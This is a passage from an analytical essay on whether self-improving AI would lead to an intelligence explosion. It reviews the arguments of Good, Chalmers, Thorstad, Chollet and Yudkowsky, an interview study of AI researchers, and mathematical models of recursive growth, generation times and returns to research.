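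The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs the further assumption that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. If people designed it, the first machine is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself.

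The fifth step, that an intelligence explosion would follow, is the weakest, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" happen. Suppose the second machine is one unit better than the first, the third is half a unit better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine then designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches two units.

Good also answered people who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when reproduction is an easier way to make human brains. He agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this claim, which assumes that a modest increase in resources produces an enormous increase in ability. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them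 how to control it.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into three premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is that, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

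"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as war, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to a tautology if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

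He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody expects refinements to it to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. Machine learning is what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Developers built today's leading systems by machine learning, and more computation and better training have kept improving them,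 which makes the second premise considerably stronger than it was in 2010.

The third premise is Good's argument again, and it rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best human designers score 1 for intelligence and can build a system that scores 1.1. The thesis implies that this system, being 10% more intelligent than its designers, can build something at least 10% better than they could, with a score of at least 1.21. That system can in turn build one that scores at least 1.33, and so on.

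Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as an example of a threshold for superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a chain of systems reaches that threshold in 49 generations. The argument relies on the thesis again for each generation after the first, and the table shows what happens if the thesis fails along the way.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | In the long run |
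|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | no limit |
| 10% for 20 generations, then none | 2.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.3 | 1.6 | no limit, but 100 takes about 6 × 10^19 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

One weak generation would only delay the result. A steady decline in the gains is fatal, even when the gains never quite stop.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and he narrowed his proportionality thesis to make it easier to defend. The thesis has to hold only for one type of system that can keep producing successors of the same type, not for every possible mind, and only for about a hundred generations. He also noted that the argument works for any ability that improves itself, such as programming, although an explosion in programming ability matters only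 if other abilities rise with it. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

The argument doesn't establish how long each generation of machines would take. To conclude that better machines would follow soon, Chalmers also assumed that AI systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop the process. People might decide against building such systems, or the systems might realise that creating successors was not in their interest.

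### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only that a sustained period of accelerating growth would then leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

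A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, replied that accelerating growth is the long-run pattern of economic history, as Roodman's model suggests, so its continuation would not be extraordinary. This reply is poor because world output has grown more slowly than Roodman's curve since about the 1970s. A better reply is that Chalmers doesn't need accelerating percentage growth. If "soon" means two decades, AI can become 100 times as intelligent by growing at a steady 26% a year. Growth at that rate still needs evidence, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

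Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad adds that machines won't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

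The same commenter pointed out that progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the research that AI systems do in a month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If it takes three times as much research, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down.

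This reply succeeds against the objection as Thorstad states it, but leaves a quantitative question that only measurement can answer. It also changes the argument, because Chalmers wrote about the intelligence of each successive system, whereas the commenter's version needs only much more research labour, which could come from running more copies at a higher speed. The commenter conceded that even if machines supply far more intellectual labour than people, this doesn't establish that any one machine is orders of magnitude smarter than a human.

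Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

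He concludes that one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic, though correct, shows only that a bottleneck would cap its speed. A tenfold cap would still allow ten years of progress in one year, which most people would call an explosion. But if half the work can't be sped up, the cap is twofold, and most wouldn't call that one. The objection rules out unlimited acceleration, but how much is possible depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for computers to finish experiments, and on whether better researchers could learn as much from fewer experiments.

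Thorstad illustrates physical limits with Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the top. Good had already given a concrete reason to doubt that it is close, because he expected computer components to switch about a million times faster than neurons, as they now do. The reply gives good reason to think that the limits are well above human thought. Thorstad's point about factories and energy still stands as another bottleneck, because it concerns how fast machines can approach those limits.

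Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33-million-fold, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

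Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, because the chess and Go results are Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure that grows exponentially, and METR published one, the time horizon, the year after his paper. It has grown a little more slowly than effective compute on the trend since 2023, and faster on the trend since 2024. So the claim that performance grows linearly at best no longer holds for every reasonable measure. But the proportionality thesis is about designing AI, and a system that completes software tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at that.

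Thorstad's strongest objections concern the evidence for that thesis. Chalmers supported it with one example. He argued that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but the difference between what they designed was large, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that Chalmers uses a single local observation to support a global claim. Growth at one point on a curve doesn't show that the growth will last, and the early days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, were the most favourable point Chalmers could have chosen. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer.

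Chalmers could reply that he needs the proportionality thesis for only a limited number of generations, and that he can replace "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout. The thesis may be true, but even with these changes the Turing example is little evidence for it. The thesis would still have to hold for forty-nine generations, and the example covers at most one. Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so they don't count as even the first generation of machines that design better machines.

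Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. If so, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad replies that effort had grown greatly, since sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This refutes Bostrom's use of the hardware record. The rest of his case is a list of ways AI might improve quickly for a while.

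### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet went further than Thorstad and denied that a mind can become much more intelligent by itself. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces part of Chollet's summary, in which he describes a brain as one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that people are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

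Chollet's other main argument was that science already improves itself, because its discoveries become instruments and methods for making further discoveries. If self-improvement were enough to cause an explosion, scientific progress should already have exploded. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but at the linear pace he saw in other sciences.

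Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would look magical to people in 1517.

His two comparisons support different sides. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn physics, so surroundings can't be the whole explanation, and the brain makes an enormous difference. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, and the stock of knowledge and tools changed in between, as Chollet says. Chollet's premise doesn't lead to his conclusion, though, because AI systems learn from the written record of civilisation and use its tools, and many of them working together would form part of one another's surroundings.

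Yudkowsky also mentioned the rapid improvement in Go programs, which had not needed self-improving AI. That year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and within three days surpassed the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. This shows how fast a machine can improve when it can generate its own experience. But a computer can simulate Go completely and can't do the same for a biology laboratory, so Chollet's point about the environment still applies wherever research depends on slow experiments.

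The comparison with science weakens the simplest form of Good's argument, because it shows that a loop of improvement can run for centuries without runaway growth. It is a weaker objection to the case where AI does AI research. Scientific discoveries improved the tools of science but hardly changed the brains that used them, and each new scientist still takes more than twenty years to raise and train. An improved AI model could join the research at once, in as many copies as the hardware allows. The claim that science progresses linearly is also hard to assess, because there is no agreed unit of discovery.

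Chollet's essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorem against general intelligence, but this more technical argument fails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem amounts only to the trivial fact that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. Real problems have structure, which is why human brains can solve them.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people about these arguments in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

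The interviewees agreed on more than the published debate suggests. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then helps with AI research, and eventually does that research by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others. Only one or two rejected recursive self-improvement outright (Field and colleagues give both figures, in different passages).

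However, 16 of the 25 expressed some doubt, on technical grounds, about whether explosive growth would happen. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought machines would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Any of these could be the part of the process that is hard to speed up.

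The clearest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Interviewees said that people at the companies have watched earlier sceptical predictions fail from close up, but also that believers are more likely to join and that the companies have investors to impress. They said that academics reward criticism, and one said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers.

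The sample can't show how common any of these views is among AI researchers. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 took part. They found seven of these through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, which made people who take the idea seriously more likely to be included. The definition they read out described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", but METR's time horizon was already growing exponentially while people did most of the work. Someone could therefore accept that definition without expecting anything faster than the existing trend.

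The interviews are also more than a year old, and one of the milestones is now much closer. A researcher at a leading company suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings away. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, less than two doublings away. But the time horizon mostly measures how well AI carries out well-defined tasks, and many interviewees expected AI to have more trouble deciding which research is worth doing.

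## The mathematics of self-improvement

Good and Chalmers made their case in words, so they never had to say exactly how much each round of self-improvement must add to keep the process going. An equation has to say how the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached. Bostrom's, from *Superintelligence*, is probably the best known:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

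Optimisation power is the design effort, from people or from the system itself, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. To predict growth from the equation, one must specify how both quantities change as the system improves.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) models a system that is improved by a fixed amount of effort from an outside team, plus its own effort in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth eventually becomes roughly linear. For example, if each extra unit of intelligence brings two units of effort and one unit of recalcitrance, intelligence ends up rising by about two units a year. Benthall says that Bostrom overlooked this second possibility, and gives much the same reason as Thorstad for why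 recalcitrance would rise, which is that the easy improvements come first.

The objection is correct under its own assumptions, but it depends on how fast recalcitrance rises. If optimisation power grows as A^a and recalcitrance as A^b, where A is capability, their ratio grows as A^(a−b). This gives the general growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, with p = a − b. In Benthall's case of rising recalcitrance, a = b = 1, so p = 0. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of capability, p = 0.5. For p to exceed 1, either recalcitrance must fall as the system improves, or optimisation power must rise more than proportionally to capability, perhaps because a better system also earns money to buy more computers.

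Benthall also argues that one essential skill, prediction, is very hard for a system to improve by rewriting itself. A program that makes predictions from data can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and can run faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get new evidence from the outside world. This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent in isolation. It is much weaker when applied to an AI company, which buys hardware and collects data all the time. The argument also doesn't show that today's software is near its limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have lately become about three times as efficient every year.

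### Solving the power law

To solve dA/dt = kA^p, put everything involving A on one side, giving A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate. If A starts at 1 and p is not 1, the result is

A^(1−p) = 1 + (1 − p)kt

If k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 per year, ordinary exponential growth doubles capability every year. The solutions are (1 + 0.347t)² for p = 0.5, 2^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.347t)² for p = 1.5.

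| Growth exponent p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Year 2.8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 56 | 1,140 | no value |

With p = 1.5, the expression inside the brackets reaches zero after 2.9 years, and A goes to infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer when p = 0.5 and 29% shorter when p = 1.5. At p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about ten months, and the infinitely many later ones together take another two years.

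For any p above 1, the time to infinity is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. Kendiukhov derives an equivalent formula. If the initial doubling time is one year, the time to infinity is 1.4 years for p = 2, 14 years for p = 1.1, and 144 years for p = 1.01. In Kendiukhov's worked example, p is 2 and growth reaches infinity 2.2 years after machines take over the design work. With p = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the takeover, it would take almost 22 years.

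Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent as low as 2 produced an infinity at all. His paper *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) then showed that the infinity comes later as the exponent p falls towards 1, and disappears only when p reaches 1 and growth becomes exponential. After ten years, growth with p = 1.01 has reached about 1,320 and the exponential has reached 1,024. A modest error in measuring capability would hide that difference, even though only the curve with p = 1.01 has a vertical asymptote.

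### When a curve reaches infinity

Nothing guarantees that the speed of improvement is a power of capability. Write it more generally as f(A), where f can be any rule that always gives a positive speed. A small climb from A to A + dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve has a mathematical singularity at t*. If it is infinite, the curve may still grow without limit, but its value is finite on every date. For example, if f(A) = A², going from 1 to 2 takes half a year, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and so on, so all the doublings together take one year. If f(A) = A, each doubling takes 0.69 years, so the total time has no limit.

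The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases and gives the double exponential described near the beginning. Capability takes 0.69 years to grow from 10 to 100, and the same time again to grow from 100 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100 million. Each step squares the capability, roughly doubling its number of digits. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the one before, and the curve that starts at 10 goes to infinity in about five months. Moravec found the same effect in slightly different equations, where squaring a single logarithm restored the singularity.

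Ray Kurzweil, though closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred the version without an infinity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory. He compared knowledge to a network such as the internet, whose value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord gives a similar argument for AI. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, then dA/dt is proportional to A log A.

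Kurzweil also thought that infinite knowledge was impossible in a finite world, but that limit doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth at lower levels of capability. Sandberg similarly criticises economists for choosing equations of knowledge growth specifically because they never reach infinity. He points out that Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists use it wherever it works.

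An earlier model of Kurzweil's avoided infinity in another way, by leaving out the effect of knowledge on computing resources. The relative growth rate of knowledge, W, was proportional to these resources, which grew exponentially on their own, so knowledge grew as a double exponential. Sandberg asks why the resources should grow on their own, since more knowledge ought to make the economy richer and pay for more computers. If they also grow with even a small power of knowledge, such as W^0.1, dW/dt is at least proportional to W^1.1, and W again reaches infinity in finite time.

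### Computers that speed up their own design

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version of an idea from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and the researchers responsible are all programs running on those computers. After one doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Together the doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

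Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a less extreme model, in which a fixed community of human researchers does the work and a budget pays for artificial ones to join it. Let C be the size of the combined community, with the human part equal to 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dC/dt = sx and d(log x)/dt = aC

where s is the rate of spending and a is a constant. A larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys a larger community. Combining the two equations gives dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + s. Once C is large the square dominates, and growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

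Solomonoff set the value of a so that people working alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. If s is 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. He calculated that C then goes to infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget, the singularity takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

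He also used the model to estimate a date. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, which he thought would match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. By 2025 the price would be $100 million. Spending a tenth of that, $10 million, every year from then on would put the infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, since he wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since each past gain had needed a radically new technology.

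The price of computing has fallen faster than Solomonoff assumed, if computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 each year. It was harder to forecast when his model would begin to apply. Its equations start when machines can do the work of computer scientists, which he thought would first require a general theory of problem solving. He said that theory might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, and cheaper hardware doesn't narrow that range much.

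A model by Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how growth might look as machines gradually take over from people. Each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, V. People add knowledge at a steady rate, which by itself produces ordinary exponential growth, and computers add more in proportion to their speed. In suitable units, this means

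dV/dt = V(1 + V)

The 1 represents people's contribution and the V beside it represents the computers'. The curve is nearly exponential while V is small, but when V is large the equation is close to dV/dt = V², which is hyperbolic. The time left before V becomes infinite is log((1 + V)/V), and the table gives this time in doubling times of the old, human-driven growth.

| Computers' contribution, compared with people's | Growth rate, compared with the old rate | Old doubling times left before infinity |
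|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 6.7 |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 3.5 |
| Equal | 2 times | 1 |
| 9 times as large | 10 times | 0.15 |

If speed used to double every two years, its growth rate reaches 10% above the old rate about seven years before speed becomes infinite. When computers contribute as much as people, two years are left. This gives some warning, but for most of the period the extra growth is small enough to mistake for an ordinary good year.

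Moravec considered his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. There is still a singularity if total computing power grows only with the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, but growth is merely exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge. Solomonoff, by contrast, suggested in an afterthought to his paper that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas directly, while human scientists have to put theirs into words. Neither had data on which effect is larger.

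Moravec's refinement is easier to see in terms of computer generations. Suppose the nth generation runs n² times as fast as the first and designs its successor proportionally faster. If the first design takes a year, the total design time is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Speed therefore doesn't have to rise exponentially for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, but adding a constant amount each generation is not enough.

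### Improvement in discrete steps

In the differential equations above, every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. But an AI company has to finish a better model, chip or training method before it can use it. The generation time is the time it takes to go once around this self-improvement loop, from one system to its improved successor. Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. For sound the steps are too short to matter, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

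A fixed delay between improvements prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt = A² and capability A starts at 1, it goes to infinity after one year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, so that each new system's capability is A + A², the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but capability is finite every year. Larger gains per round would make the numbers larger but still finite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any date. Ord gets the same result if improvement is continuous but depends on the capability reached some fixed time earlier, so the result doesn't require a company to finish one project before it starts another.

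A singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, gives the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Ord calls these two conditions the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary for capability to pass every level by a finite date. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that bound. Together the conditions are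 sufficient, because all the rounds finish by a finite date and capability grows without limit over those rounds.

Large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two extreme cases. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case has a singularity, because only its generation times add up to a finite total.

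But we can infer very little from this about which process would be more alarming to live through. If both start at 1, the process without a singularity passes 10^600 in just over two years. The one with a singularity takes a century to reach about 500, then goes to infinity in the next seven months. The theorem classifies processes by what happens after infinitely many rounds, which can be a poor guide to what happens in the next decade.

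A minimum generation time leads to the same conclusion with more realistic numbers. Suppose each round of improvement doubles capability, and the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the times kept halving, capability would go to infinity after 24 months. But suppose no round can take less than one month, perhaps because training a new model always takes that long. Capability then rises 16-fold in the first 22.5 months and doubles every month after that, which is 4,096-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity, but after 34.5 months capability has grown 65,536-fold, compared with about 7-fold if the original 12-month doubling had continued.

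Some floor like this seems very likely to exist. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, that better methods for training a model from scratch take months, and that a program can rewrite the software tools around an existing model in seconds. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. They would probably run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops supplied a better model.

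Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a company releases one system a year, each with the square of the previous system's capability (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, as in the example above before it reached the floor. But the generation time is always a year, so this company will never reach a singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, since a chart of capability alone doesn't show them.

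### From human speed to machine speed

Ord uses the lower limit on generation time to sketch a plausible intelligence explosion in four phases. He assumes each round multiplies capability by the same factor. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. When the rounds can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling, which makes the machine-speed exponential the early part of an S-curve.

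In the example with a one-month floor, the super-exponential phase ends after less than two years, having raised capability only about 16-fold. With a ceiling a million times the starting level, nearly all the remaining growth would happen at the steady machine pace, and growth would slow markedly around month 38. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the first two years would have described the acceleration correctly but mispredicted all the growth that followed.

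The order of the phases depends on which limit comes first. If capability reaches its ceiling before generation time reaches its floor, growth goes straight from accelerating to levelling off. If each round adds a fixed amount rather than multiplying capability by a fixed factor, the third phase is a steep straight line. Capability may also level off below the limit of intelligence itself. Ord lists possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and training data that lacks important information. Intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and they need not produce the all-knowing machine that some discussions assume.

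### What measurements can decide

Suppose a laboratory has measured its progress perfectly while capability rose from 1 to 1,000, and found that p was 1.5 throughout. With k at 0.693, this rise took 2.8 years. All of the laboratory's measurements are consistent with two different futures. If p stays at 1.5, capability will go to infinity 33 days later. If the growth rate instead stops rising at 1,000, capability will double about every 12 days, reaching about 7,400 after 33 days, and will never become infinite.

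The integral for t* covers all levels up to infinity, so changing f(A) over any finite range, as long as it remains positive, adds or removes only a finite amount of time. A process with p = 0.5 up to 1,000 can still have a singularity if p is higher from there on. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. Rising growth rates don't prove there will be one either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but always finite.

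Jafari and colleagues are more confident. They prove that if the speed of improvement is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, capability goes to infinity by the date the power-law formula gives. If p is at or below 1 and k is bounded, it never reaches infinity. They want companies to use estimates of p to certify that runaway growth can't happen. The theorems are correct, but their conditions have to hold at every level of capability the system will reach, and benchmark records cover only the levels it has already passed.

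Ord would still treat a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it, and he would also want to know whether p was rising or falling. Engineering knowledge can sometimes be more informative than a fitted curve. If people know that no useful round of improvement can take less than a week, they can rule out a singularity without measuring p, though not a change too fast for anyone to manage.

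### What the equations leave out

The constant k combines most of what an AI company spends money on into one number. Jafari and colleagues treat computing power, data, energy and capital as separate quantities, each with its own limits, and argue that such limits can rule out a singularity whatever the benchmark records show. A data centre, for example, has a fixed power supply and cooling capacity, and its chips can move only so much data in and out of memory. A limit on power limits the number of operations, but it limits the speed of improvement only if each operation can add no more than some fixed amount of capability, and better algorithms keep raising what an operation can achieve.

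Other inputs can speed up growth. Sandberg reviews an economic model in which new technology depends on both existing technology and the stock of capital, and capital grows with output. Suppose doubling technology alone raises the speed of invention by 52%, an exponent of 0.6, and doubling capital alone does the same. Each exponent is below 1, but because capital grows along with technology, they add up to 1.2, and output can go to infinity even with a constant population. A researcher who measured only how AI speeds up research, and left out the chips bought with its profits, could conclude that growth will slow down when the whole system is accelerating.

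A model of city growth in the same review suggests what might happen near the singular date. Larger cities produce more wealth and inventions per person, so the model's growth is super-exponential until resources run short. Growth then reverses, and the city eventually collapses unless an innovation lifts the resource limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so the innovations have to arrive faster and faster. If AI progress depends on a series of new technologies, as Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves supposes, hyperbolic growth would require the intervals between them to keep shrinking.

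None of these equations accounts for competing companies, failed projects, or managers who misallocate resources. According to Sandberg, Hamacher criticized the models of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil for this omission and offered a model of supply and demand in which prices can become chaotic. Small uncertainties then grow until prediction fails, even if no quantity goes to infinity.

The equations also describe different quantities. Solomonoff's C is the amount of research labour, and Moravec's V is the speed of computers. Either could go to infinity without producing a mind cleverer than the best human scientist. Ord makes the same point about recent economic models in which A stands for computational efficiency, and calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards such models as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that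 was more effective. Efficiency has the practical advantage over intelligence that researchers can measure it, so they can estimate how much extra research each further doubling has taken, and whether p for AI software is likely to be above or below 1.

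## Returns to AI research

Economists have an equation for how much research each further advance takes. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and several models of self-improving AI now start from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The constant λ reflects how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the speed by only 41%, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for one another. The constant β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's objections. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is higher, their percentage gains shrink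 as technology advances, so steady growth takes more and more researchers.

### When AI supplies the researchers

If AI does the research, better technology brings its own additional researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that a company devotes to research. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, the workforce is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

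dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this is the general growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

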